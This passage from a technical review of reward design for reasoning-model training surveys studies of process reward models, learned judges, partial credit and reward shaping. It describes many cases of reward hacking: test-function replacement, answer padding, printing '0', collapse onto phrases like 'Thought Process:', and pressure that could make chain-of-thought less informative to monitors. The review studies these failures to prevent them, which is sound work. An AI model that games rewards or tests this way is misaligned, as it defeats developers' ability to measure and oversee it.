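The measure of soundness isn't independent of the reward, however. Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training data and judged the final solutions. If Gemini overlooked some kind of flaw, a policy could earn reward for it in training and still pass the evaluation.

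Human labels for both policies offer a partial check on Gemini's judgments. Annotators disagreed with only 1 of its 253 approvals for the rubric-trained policy and 8 of its 218 for the outcome-trained one. This gives no sign that the rubric-trained policy had learned to fool Gemini, at least after 200 training steps and as far as human readers could tell. Gemini erred more often when it rejected solutions, since annotators considered 93 of the roughly 390 it rejected to be sound. Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations, but the 98.1% precision they cite measures how often its approvals were correct.

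The improvement looks much smaller under the same labels. The rubric-trained policy reached 153 of its 457 right answers (33%) through unsound solutions, compared with 38% for the outcome-trained policy. That difference could easily be chance. Right answers with sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, so the rubric reward seems to have produced more sound solutions without reducing the number of unsound ones.

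The 71% figure differs partly because Mang and colleagues excluded solutions to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, on the grounds that a rubric reward can't correct them. But unsound solutions with perfect scores are the reward's false positives, and a policy that games the reward would write more of them. If the policy had learned to write Miracle Steps that got full marks, this count would leave them out and make Miracle Steps look rarer than they were. Some unsound solutions were probably excluded, since 17.6% of the solutions to which the trained reward model gave its top score were unsound.

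The rubric-trained policy also wrote longer answers. Mang and colleagues rule out padding because longer answers were less likely to be correct, with a correlation of −0.24, but padding that raised the reward without improving the reasoning could produce the same correlation. A better test would compare the rewards of long and short answers that are equally sound.

### What a step score measures

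PRMs don't automatically measure soundness either. When Mang and colleagues used a public PRM to detect right answers with unsound reasoning, it reached an F1 score of 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the rubric model. (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.) They chose the best threshold for each model, so the PRM's result wasn't due to a bad threshold. The test favours the rubric model, which gets a marking scheme for each problem while the PRM doesn't.

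Part of the difficulty may lie in the labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish value labels, such as those from sampled continuations, from correctness labels. Only correctness labels are meant to measure whether the reasoning is sound. A PRM with perfect value labels would still reward unsound steps that lead to a right answer, as the outcome checker does, and a policy could also exploit the errors of an imperfect PRM.

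### Pressure on the reasoning text

An outcome reward ignores the reasoning text, so it gives the policy no direct incentive to make bad reasoning look good. Annotators could still see the missing derivations in the outcome-trained solutions. Similarly, in the train problems of Helff and colleagues, a list of train names is easy to recognise as a list.

Training on step rewards changes the written steps that reviewers use to judge the reasoning. If a policy learns to write bad steps that the PRM overrates, those steps may also mislead other readers. The policy can then reason better on average while the solutions that pass review become less reliable. Suppose a policy writes 100 right answers, 40 of them with unsound reasoning, and a reviewer passes every sound solution and catches 90% of the unsound ones. The reviewer passes 64 solutions, of which 4, or 6%, are unsound. Now suppose that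 training on step scores reduces the unsound solutions to 30 but disguises them so that the reviewer catches only half. The reviewer then passes 85 solutions, of which 15, or 18%, are unsound.

No experiment described so far shows a policy misleading human readers by gaming a PRM. When policies gamed PRMs completely, they wrote outputs like "Thank you.", which would not mislead anyone. The intermediate cases are more worrying, such as the long, elaborate wrong answers that Tiwari and colleagues' policy wrote for the Skywork PRM. Much of the extra reward for these answers came from their wording, but nobody tested whether it also misled human readers.

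The same concern applies to safety monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's reasoning (its *chain of thought*) and flags signs of misbehaviour. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), this reasoning may reveal things that training discourages in the output, such as an intent to misbehave. Rewarding the reasoning text can make it less informative to monitors.

OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. A PRM that scores the chain of thought is an automated grader, so following the guideline literally would rule it out. A developer could still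 score only the steps of the final written solution, but the same network writes both the solution and the chain of thought, and habits may carry over.

OpenAI has not always followed this guideline. Earlier in 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had read the reasoning text in some training runs. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough such pressure would degrade the text. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. So limited grading of reasoning text may do little harm. But the graders in those runs supplied only part of the reward, and a PRM that supplies all of it would probably put much more pressure on the text.

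In the table, a proxy is *blind* to a goal if the reward doesn't respond to it, and *distorted* if the reward responds to the wrong features.

| Gold reward | Checked outcome reward | Learned step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Accurate except for the checker's errors | Distorted: steps can score well and still lead to a wrong answer |
| Right answer by valid steps | Blind to the steps | Distorted by steps that the PRM overrates, and partly blind if its labels measure value |
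| Reasoning text that is informative to monitors | Blind, with only indirect pressure on the text | Distorted: the policy is rewarded for text that looks good to the PRM |

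## Is the weakness due to scoring many steps or to scoring with a learned model?

The runs in which policies gamed PRMs can't show whether the gaming was caused by the number of scores or by the learned scorer. Separating these causes requires also testing many scores from a program and one score from a learned model, both of which the usual comparison leaves out.

| | One score per answer | Several scores or partial credit |
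|---|---|---|
| Program | Answer matching, all-or-nothing unit tests | Credit per test, rules that check each action or claim |
| Learned model | ORM, language-model judge | PRM |

Neither the number of scores nor the learned model is enough to explain the weakness on its own, because policies have gamed both rewards with many scores and rewards from a learned model. If the number of scores were the cause, policies should game partial credit and rule-checked steps but not language-model judges, and if the learned model were the cause, they should do the reverse.

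### Partial credit from tests

The simplest way to get several scores from a program is to reward each unit test that an answer passes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) defines two rewards for the same programming problems. The all-or-nothing reward is 3.0 if the code passes every test, and the partial reward is 3.0 times the share of tests passed. Both add 0.5 for code that compiles. The environment has a deliberate loophole. The prompt names the function that runs the tests, and a policy can replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

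Replacing the tests should earn 3.5 points under either reward, because the fake function can report that everything passed. Partial credit changes only what honest attempts earn. A program that passes six of ten tests gets 0.5 points under the all-or-nothing reward and 2.3 under the partial one, so the advantage of cheating shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.2. By this arithmetic, splitting the reward into smaller parts adds no incentive to replace the tests.

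Partial credit can be gamed in a different way, though. If half of a problem's tests expect the answer "true", a program that always returns "true" earns 2.0 points without reading its input.

Something similar happened in *Agnostics* (2025), which describes a method for training models to program in many languages. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on Codeforces problems in Lua. A program that passed every test earned a reward of 1, and one that ran without an error but printed a wrong result earned 0.2. The average partial credit rose faster than the average full credit. In many answers, the model announced a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0". The resulting models scored below a comparison model on two test sets, far below on one of them.

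A weak policy can earn more reward by printing "0" than by trying to solve the problem. Suppose a share p of honest attempts are right and a share e crash. Their average reward is p + 0.2(1 − p − e), which is above the 0.2 for printing "0" only if p is greater than e/4. If 40% of honest attempts crash, for example, more than 10% have to be completely right. On hard problems, when no answer in a group is right, the 0.2 creates the only difference in reward, between programs that run and programs that crash, so training pushes the policy towards anything that runs.

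This reward used no neural network, and the program always applied its rule correctly. The designers rewarded running without an error, which a policy could achieve without working on the problem.

### Rules that check each action

Other programmed rewards score the steps themselves. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes phone calls for someone. A program can easily tell that the agent called outside business hours, but not whether the conversation is going well. *RLVP* therefore penalizes each action that breaks a rule and credits each action that meets a requirement, such as completing a check before acting. It also gives a separate outcome reward for finishing the task.

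They explain when such a signal helps with a formula for the spread of rewards within a group. If the total reward is R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ the score from the rules and β its weight, then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β·Cov(O, Φ)

When all the attempts fail, O is the same for each, so the first and last terms are zero. The policy then learns only if the attempts differ in Φ. Penalties usually make them differ, because early in training some attempts break a rule and others don't. Credit for progress often doesn't, because on a hard task no attempt makes progress.

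Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, a set of tasks an agent does by typing commands into a computer. They penalised destructive commands, such as deleting directories. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward plus penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
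| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The difference in tasks solved is well within the variation between seeds. The policy took about three times as many productive actions, so it didn't avoid penalties by becoming passive. But it solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so this result can't show much about how penalties would affect a capable policy's performance. On simpler simulated tasks, which policies of this size can solve, outcome-only training led to a broken rule in nearly every episode, and the combined reward brought violations close to zero while success stayed high. The evaluation presumably defined violations by the same rules as training, so it would have missed a switch to harmful actions outside those rules.

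Li and Shi also tested the penalty without an outcome reward, and success fell to zero on every seed. They call this the *inaction trap*, because the easiest way to avoid breaking a rule is to do nothing. The PRM-only runs under the minimum rule ended in much the same way, with policies answering "Thank you." or writing one safe sentence. This failure doesn't require a learned scorer to make mistakes, because a reward that penalises flaws and gives no credit for finishing the task favours empty answers.

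### Rules that check each claim

Programs can also check steps in written reasoning if the task has enough structure. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) applies this to risk-of-bias assessment, in which a reviewer judges how likely it is that flaws in a medical study distorted its result. Guidelines specify the criteria and how to reach a verdict from them, so a program can check every intermediate step. The paper calls this program a verifiable process reward model and presents it as a remedy for the opacity, bias and reward hacking of neural judges.

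In a related method, Kim et al. (2026) first fine-tune a model to state its intermediate claims in a fixed format, then use a program to extract and check those claims. They reward the model for both its claims and its final prediction.

These rewards remove one way to game a PRM, because confident phrasing can't make a wrong claim pass when a program checks it against a rule. But a policy may still be able to guess. Suppose an assessment has five yes-or-no criteria and the right answer to each is "yes" for 80% of studies. A policy that always writes "yes" earns four of the five step rewards on average without reading the study. Rewarding it only when every step is right cuts its success rate to about 33% if the criteria are independent. Pronesti and colleagues describe that stricter condition as their aim. In this example, most of the deterrent to guessing comes from requiring every step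 to be right.

### One score from a language-model judge

A language-model judge reads the policy's answer, usually alongside a reference answer, and returns a single verdict. Developers use such judges where exact matching would reject too many right answers. If scoring many steps caused the weakness, these judges should be about as hard to game as a checker.

Learned judges are often easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhao and colleagues gave several judges responses consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a susceptible judge, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

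Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on MATH problems against a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, and the policy collapsed in 5 of 10 random seeds. Most of the collapsed policies converged on empty answers within about 170 steps. The judge had the same flaw in all ten runs, so whether a policy exploited it within the training time depended partly on chance in sampling.

They then fine-tuned the judge to reject the texts that had fooled it. This cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets. A new search still found texts that the repaired judges accepted in 8.75% to 31% of cases.

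The kind of learned model also matters. A *generative* verifier writes out its verdict, while a *discriminative* one outputs a class or a number. According to Gupta and Joshi, Huang and colleagues compared both with a rule-based checker as rewards for training on mathematics. The rule-based checker rejected some right answers, and the policy trained on it ended with lower accuracy. The fine-tuned generative verifier's reward diverged from true accuracy near training step 450. The policy didn't hack the discriminative verifier. In separate tests on fixed inputs, simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative ones stayed robust.

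A plausible reason is that a generative verifier continues the text it has just read, so a phrase that normally comes before a good solution can steer it towards approval. But the discriminative verifier is also learned and gives one score per answer, so being learned can't fully explain why the generative verifier failed. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues retrained after every round and the rubric model of Mang and colleagues each gave a single learned score, and both also improved the policy's reasoning in short training runs.

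In another study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, judges with accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was at the start, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a judge that is usually right would still accept an empty answer.

The collapses onto "Thought Process:" and empty text closely resemble those in the PRM-only runs. In both cases, the policy learned to produce an output that earned a high score whatever the problem was. So a learned scorer can cause this failure even when it gives only one score per answer, and even in a role where developers would normally have a reference answer.

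### A task with a computable true score

Most of these experiments use final accuracy as the gold reward, which leaves out the quality of the reasoning. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026) built a task where a program can compute the true score of an explanation exactly. They could then add one known flaw at a time to the reward and observe what the policy learned.

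The task uses *gates*, ordered lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. A gate reads ten features of a request, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute the decision for every one. The policy has to explain a gate's decision by naming the features that caused it.

A set of features is *sufficient* if their values fix the decision whatever the other features are. It is a *minimal sufficient reason* if removing any feature would break this. Precision P is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall R is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. The true score is

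2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. If three features decide a case and the explanation cites exactly those three, it scores 1. If it cites the same three and five irrelevant ones, precision drops to 3/8 and the score to 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then built faulty versions of this reward. The *outcome-only* version checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons. The *sufficiency proxy* checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so it gives full marks to both the explanation with three features and the one with eight. The *recall-only* version likewise does not penalize irrelevant features. Other versions misread each feature at random with a fixed probability, confuse similar features, or use a language model to read the explanation.

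### The selection-error audit

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues audited each faulty reward. They generated explanations for 60 requests and controlled which features each explanation cited, so some were faithful, some padded and some wrong. They then computed each reward's selection error over pairs of explanations with different true scores.

The audit counts a tie as half an error, so a reward that gives every explanation the same score gets a selection error of 0.5. The outcome-only reward's 0.504 therefore means that it can't rank explanations, not that it scores bad ones higher. The sufficiency proxy's error is lower, at 0.208, but more dangerous, because it can include a consistent bias that a policy can exploit. The audit also records the *sign* of a reward's errors. An *optimistic* reward scores explanations above their true value on average, and a *pessimistic* one scores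 them below it.

They next trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps on each reward, using groups of eight explanations and a method close to GRPO. The policy had already learned the task format from examples and started with a true score of 0.731 on gates outside the training set. Paired figures in the table are from two random seeds.

| Reward used in training | Selection error | Silent steps out of 150 | True score after training |
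|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.208 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
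| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |

(The language model's selection error comes from the training gates, and the others come from the probe explanations.)

With the sufficiency proxy, the policy learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. In the run that ended at a true score of 0.667, the proxy gave the final policy 0.940. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations didn't get longer in words, so a developer tracking length would have missed the padding. The recall-only reward led to the same behaviour, with a final proxy score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

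The policy barely gamed the outcome-only reward because there was almost no reward left to gain. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps produced silent groups. The true score fell from 0.731 to 0.714, which is within measurement error.

Arunkumar and colleagues measure damage as the distance from the exact-reward runs, which averaged 0.871. By this measure, damage was 0.157 in the outcome-only run and 0.204 in the lower-damage sufficiency run. These figures look similar because 0.140 of each is improvement that the policy missed. The rest, 0.017 for the outcome-only run and 0.064 for the sufficiency run, is actual decline. The distinction matters to a developer choosing between a reward that fails to improve the policy and one that makes it worse.

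### Noise in many small verdicts

The runs with random misreadings are the most direct evidence on whether the number of scores matters. The reward combines ten readings, one per feature, and the policy receives only the combined result. At a 15% error rate, the chance that at least one reading is wrong is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The true score ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in the runs with 15% errors and at 0.641 with 30% errors, all below the starting point and about as low as with the sufficiency proxy.

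Arunkumar and colleagues call this effect dilution, though the policy got worse. It isn't reward hacking, because the noisy rewards fell along with the true score, and the number of cited features didn't climb as it did in the padding runs. The random errors hurt learning but gave the policy nothing to exploit. The damage also depended on the optimiser. The 15% run collapsed to 0.083 under an earlier set-up that didn't limit the size of each update.

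### The learned judge that did no harm

The run with a language model as the reward ended at 0.865, level with the exact reward. Before training, the language model gave the policy's explanations 0.884 on average when their true score was 0.731, so Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to hack it. The audit on the training gates had found a fairly low selection error and slightly pessimistic scores, which correctly suggested that the policy would not.

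This is weaker evidence for learned rewards than it may appear. The language model, a small Claude model from Anthropic, only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program then compared them with the gate's real reasons. A PRM or a judge of whole solutions has to decide whether the reasoning is good, which leaves far more room for a policy to find text that the network overrates. The result also comes from a single run of 150 steps. It does support using a learned model to extract claims and a program to check them.

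### Predicting the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

damage ≈ β·s·u

Here s is the selection error, u is the share of training steps that aren't silent, and β is 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the sufficiency run that ended at 0.667, the audit's s of 0.208 and a u of 0.55 give a predicted damage of 0.21, close to the measured 0.204. For the outcome-only run, u is 0.087, and the formula gives 0.08, about half the measured damage.

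The formula combines two effects that Egashira and colleagues' overall error rates couldn't separate. A reward that ranks badly can do little harm because it nearly always gives no signal, but the same ranking errors do more harm if they favour a behaviour the policy can reach. Rewards with the wrong score level but mostly the right order did little damage. When Arunkumar and colleagues deleted one rule from the reward's gate, its scores were far below the true ones, yet the policy ended at 0.875 and 0.840. Under GRPO, an error that lowers every score in a group equally cancels out.

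However, developers can't apply the formula elsewhere. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted it after the runs, and its constants changed when they repeated the experiment with different software and hardware. On the second set-up, β was 0.565 for optimistic rewards and 0.175 for pessimistic ones, less than a third of the original values. Optimistic rewards still did more harm per unit of selection error, but the uncertainty is too large to say how much more.

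### What failed to replicate

The replication used two models, Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, and varied the training set-up in several ways. Training on the sufficiency proxy gave a worse true score than training on the exact reward in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller gap, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for it.

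The hack did more harm when the model started out better at the task. Phi-3.5-mini's true score fell by 0.017 when it started at 0.672, and by 0.087 when more preparation had raised its starting score to 0.764. A policy apparently needs some skill at the task before it can exploit the reward's weakness.

The silent outcome-only reward was also more harmful than it first looked. In one replication run it caused 0.094 of damage, about the same as the sufficiency proxy's 0.093, while the reward stayed near its maximum.

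Arunkumar and colleagues also converted 14 public authorisation rule sets into gates. Training on these revealed little, because most decisions depended on only one or two features and the policy was already good at explaining them. Even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and no reward caused damage distinguishable from zero.

The true score is exact in that a program computes its formula without error, but on the real gates that formula rewards padding. In a separate test on those gates, the policy that had learned to pad on the artificial gates cited nearly every feature and got the highest average score of any version, 0.779 against 0.728 for the untrained base. The penalty for citing everything is small when a gate has few features and many of them matter.

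### What the four combinations implicate

The sufficiency proxy is a program that gives one score per answer, and the policy still gamed it, much as models gamed the train-labelling checker by listing names. Programs also assigned the partial credit for code that merely runs and the penalties that led to inaction. A reward can be gamed if some behaviour earns reward, is easy for the policy to produce and doesn't require doing the task, even when the scoring involves no neural network and only one score per answer.

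A learned scorer still seems to add more risk than a larger number of scores, because its flaws are harder to find in advance. A careful reader could have predicted each of the programmed failures from the reward rule alone. The Lua reward gave 0.2 to any program that ran, the sufficiency proxy did not penalize extra features, and the isolated penalty gave no reward for acting. But a judge's instructions would not reveal that it accepts "Thought Process:". Someone has to search for such texts, and Li, Wu and Liu found more of them even after repairing their judge.

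Scoring many steps has narrower effects than scoring with a learned model. Mainly, the model pads its answers with extra steps when the step scores are summed, and it also learns from groups of attempts where a checker would give no signal. In RLVP, this extra learning mostly pushed the model towards doing the task, because an outcome reward remained in place.

The evidence for this ranking is thin. Gupta and Joshi list Li, Wu and Liu's study among results that rest on a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. The Lua result comes from one 4-billion-parameter model, and the RLVP benchmark was too hard for its policy. Arunkumar and colleagues trained nothing larger than 4 billion parameters, and their only learned judge determined a small part of the reward.

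None of these studies varied both factors on the same problems with the same policy. The gates would make such an experiment possible because a program can determine which features matter for every request. Researchers could train a network on those labels, then reward the policy in four ways, using either the network or the program to score either each cited feature or the whole explanation. If both versions scored by the network led to padding and neither version scored by the program did, the learned model would be the cause. If padding appeared whenever features were scored separately, regardless of the scorer, the cause would be the number of scores.

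## Can step scores be added to a checked outcome without adding new ways to cheat?

A designer can keep the checker's outcome reward and add a PRM's step scores to it. One kind of added reward provably creates no new way to cheat, but the same proof implies a limit on how much a model can learn from that reward.

### A bonus that cancels out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. The designer picks a *potential*, a number that rates each unfinished solution. Let Φₜ be the potential after t steps and Φ₀ the potential of the bare question. The bonus for step t is the change in potential:

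Fₜ = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

(With a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, the first term is multiplied by that factor. Training on reasoning usually leaves it at 1.) Over a solution of T steps, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so

F₁ + F₂ + … + F_T = Φ_T − Φ₀

Φ₀ depends only on the question. If the designer also sets the potential of every finished solution to zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ₀ for every possible answer. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward can't change which policy is best.

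Suppose the designer uses the poor PRM's scores on the tank problem as potentials, with 0.5 for the bare question, 0.98 and 0.90 after the first two steps, and zero at the end. The bonuses are the changes in potential, +0.48, −0.08 and −0.90, which total −0.50. Adding twenty empty steps that score 0.2 each would raise a plain sum of scores by 4.0, but the bonuses would still total −0.50.

The guarantee requires the final potential to be the same for every answer, and raw PRM scores don't meet this condition. Any step reward can be written as a difference of potentials by using the running total of the scores as the potential, but the final potential is then the sum of all the scores, which the policy can raise by padding the answer with extra steps.

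The guarantee has a price. With potential-based bonuses, a step's credit (the rewards from that step onward) is the checked outcome minus Φₜ₋₁. The policy had already fixed Φₜ₋₁ before writing step t, so the bonus is the same whichever step comes next. It can make learning less noisy, but it can't favour a good next step over a bad one. When every answer in a group fails, the average push from the bonuses is therefore zero, and those are the groups where designers most want help from a PRM. (Algorithms that credit a step only with nearby rewards let the potential matter more, at least for a while.)

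So a PRM can teach the policy something the checker can't only if its scores influence which steps the policy prefers, and then the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. The methods below differ mainly in how much influence they give those scores.

### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) published the first detailed study of the problem, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with a checked outcome reward and then added learned rewards to it. To train their PRM, they sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step good if any of them reached the right answer. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set after training with each reward.

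| Reward | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.9 |
| Checked outcome | 30.6 |
| Checked outcome plus ORM | 30.6 |
| Checked outcome plus raw PRM scores | 11.2 |
| Checked outcome plus PRM with Clip | 30.3 |
| Checked outcome plus PRM with Delta | 30.7 |
| Checked outcome plus PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

The ORM added nothing, probably because it only estimates what the checker already measures. The raw PRM scores left the policy much worse than it was before training. Its score was 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data and fell further after that.

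The policy had learned to pad its answers. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote a few sensible steps and then a long run of fragments such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing". The PRM correctly gave these fragments low scores of 0.12 or 0.13, but the scores were positive and the total reached 146. A right answer earned 5 in the main set-up, so the checker's verdict hardly affected the reward.

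*Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

r′ = min(r − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.98 gets 0 and an empty step that scores 0.2 gets −0.5, so padding lowers the total. But no step can get a positive reward, so on problems the policy can't solve, writing almost nothing is the safest choice, as in the runs that took the minimum step score. The success reward of 5 counteracts this when the policy has a fair chance of being right.

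*Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the checked outcome. Everything after step k cancels, so the credit for step k is

score of step k + checked outcome

Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. The reversal means that a step's credit includes the step's own score, which the step can change, instead of the previous potential, which it can't. Gao, Xu and colleagues correctly stress that the return of a whole solution is bounded, since it equals the first step's score plus the outcome. But training adjusts each step according to that step's credit, so it still rewards a phrase that the PRM overrates.

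Delta alone should even reward a policy for delaying the end of its solution, because the last step earns only the outcome reward, while every earlier step also earns its score. If the PRM gives a restatement of the problem 0.98, adding one before finishing raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by about 20 percentage points (0.98 divided by 5). The accuracy of 30.7% gives no sign that the policy learned to do this in five passes. Applying Clip first removes the incentive, because no step can then earn more than zero from its score. This may be why the combination did best.

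The combined method gained little over the checked outcome alone. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it changed MATH accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points. Clip and Delta mostly stopped the PRM from doing harm.

A fixed PRM can still ruin a training run when a checker supplies part of the reward. Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE's code to add PRM scores to the checked outcome in a plain sum. They ran each combination with three seeds, and one run of Qwen2.5-7B with a supervised PRM failed before the first checkpoint. When a policy began gaming the reward later in a run, they reported the last checkpoint before that happened, so their averages show the results of stopping training in time.

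### Retraining the scorer as the policy changes

The PRIME method of Cui and colleagues keeps the step scores but doesn't leave the scorer fixed. The scorer is a language model, π_φ, that starts as a copy of the policy. A second copy, π_ref, never changes. The reward for a token is

r = β log(π_φ(token) / π_ref(token)), with β = 0.05

so a token earns a positive reward if the trained copy finds it more likely than the frozen one does. The sum over all tokens, put through the function σ, is the predicted probability that the answer is right. For example, if each of 300 tokens is 10% more likely under the trained copy, the sum is 1.43 and the prediction is about 81%.

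In each round, the policy answers a batch of problems, the checker marks the answers, and the marks train both the scorer and the policy. For each token, the method then adds two advantages. The first compares the answer's checked outcome with the average outcome of the other answers to the problem. The second adds up the token rewards from that token on, after subtracting the other answers' average token reward from each. Padding therefore raises the second advantage only if its tokens score above that average.

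*rePIRL* (2026), which proposes a different way to learn step rewards, points out that PRIME's token reward is the change in a value estimate from one token to the next. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate values cancel, as they do with shaping bonuses. But the final value is the scorer's estimate of whether the whole answer is right, which isn't zero, so the policy can still earn reward by writing answers that the scorer overrates.

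Retraining the scorer limits this cheating. Each round produces 1,024 marked answers. If a new trick appears in 1% of them, the scorer sees about ten examples and learns to stop rewarding the trick if the checker marked them wrong. To keep cheating, the policy would have to find new tricks faster than the scorer unlearns old ones. Cui and colleagues report that updating the scorer during training was key to their results.

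Retraining the scorer can't correct the checker's mistakes. If the policy cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 and the checker accepts the answer, retraining teaches the scorer to reward the tokens that did the cancelling. A test suite that passes wrong code would likewise teach it to reward that code. PRIME can therefore reduce gaming of the learned scorer to roughly the level of the checker it learns from, but no lower.

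After 240 updates, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one trained only on checked outcomes and 28.8% before training. The size of that gap is uncertain because PRIME's average rose 4.5 points, more than its lead, between updates 160 and 240. It had been 36.8% at update 80 and 36.5% at update 160.

### Step scores only where every answer fails

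VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, uses the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the policy learns from the checker alone. If every answer is right, the policy learns nothing, as usual. If every answer is wrong, the method gives each step the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all the steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

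The experiments also included a policy trained only on the product of the PRM's step scores, and versions of both methods with the gate added or removed. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | GSM8K, 1.5B policy | MATH, 1.5B policy | GSM8K, 7B policy | MATH, 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked outcome only | 71.11 | 39.80 | 92.33 | 61.67 |
| PRM product only | 31.16 | 14.20 | 92.00 | 61.00 |
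| PRM product, only where every answer fails | 71.00 | 39.60 | not run | not run |
| VeriGate without the gate | 67.70 | 34.00 | not run | not run |
| VeriGate | 72.10 | 41.60 | 92.33 | 62.33 |

The gate prevented nearly all of the damage. Even the crude product was harmless when applied only to groups where every answer was wrong, although it halved the small policy's GSM8K score when applied to every group. VeriGate's more careful way of assigning credit added a point or two.

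Agrawal and colleagues report an average gain of about 20% for the small policy, but this is an average of relative gains. In percentage points, the average score across six benchmarks rose by 3.0. Most of that came from AMC, a small set of contest questions, where the score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The average gain on the other five benchmarks was 1.1 points.

The VeriGate paper also offers a proof that the method is harder to game. If every cumulative score in a group is multiplied by the same positive number or rises by the same amount, the advantages don't change, so the policy learns nothing from the inflation. The proof is correct but covers little of what a policy would do. Training finds a trick when only some answers in a group use it, so the group's scores don't all change in the same way. The proof also doesn't cover a PRM that scores every step 0.1 too high, because cumulative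 scores then rise more where more steps remain.

The cumulative sum also rewards padding again. Suppose a group has two wrong answers. One has five steps that score 0.5 each, and the other has the same five steps followed by twenty empty ones that score 0.2 each. The first step has a cumulative score of 2.5 in the short answer and 6.5 in the padded one. The average over all 30 steps is 2.57, so training pushes down every step of the short answer and pushes up the padded answer's five real steps and first eight empty ones. The gate limits this to groups where every answer is wrong, but before training, the small policy produced such groups on nearly half of the MATH problems.

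The evidence on whether VeriGate's policy learned to fool the PRM comes from Math-Shepherd, a second PRM not used in training. The average scores on a set of hard problems were as follows.

| Training reward | Score from the PRM used in training | Score from Math-Shepherd | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM product only | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The policy trained on the PRM alone scored well with that PRM but not with any other judge, which is good evidence of gaming. VeriGate's policy scored better with an outside PRM, Math-Shepherd, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that its reasoning had improved. But it got no more of these problems right, and Math-Shepherd is also a learned model whose scores are supposed to track the chance of a right answer. They don't report Math-Shepherd's score for a policy trained only on the checker, so it's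 unclear whether VeriGate raised that score or only lowered it less.

### Ranking only the right answers

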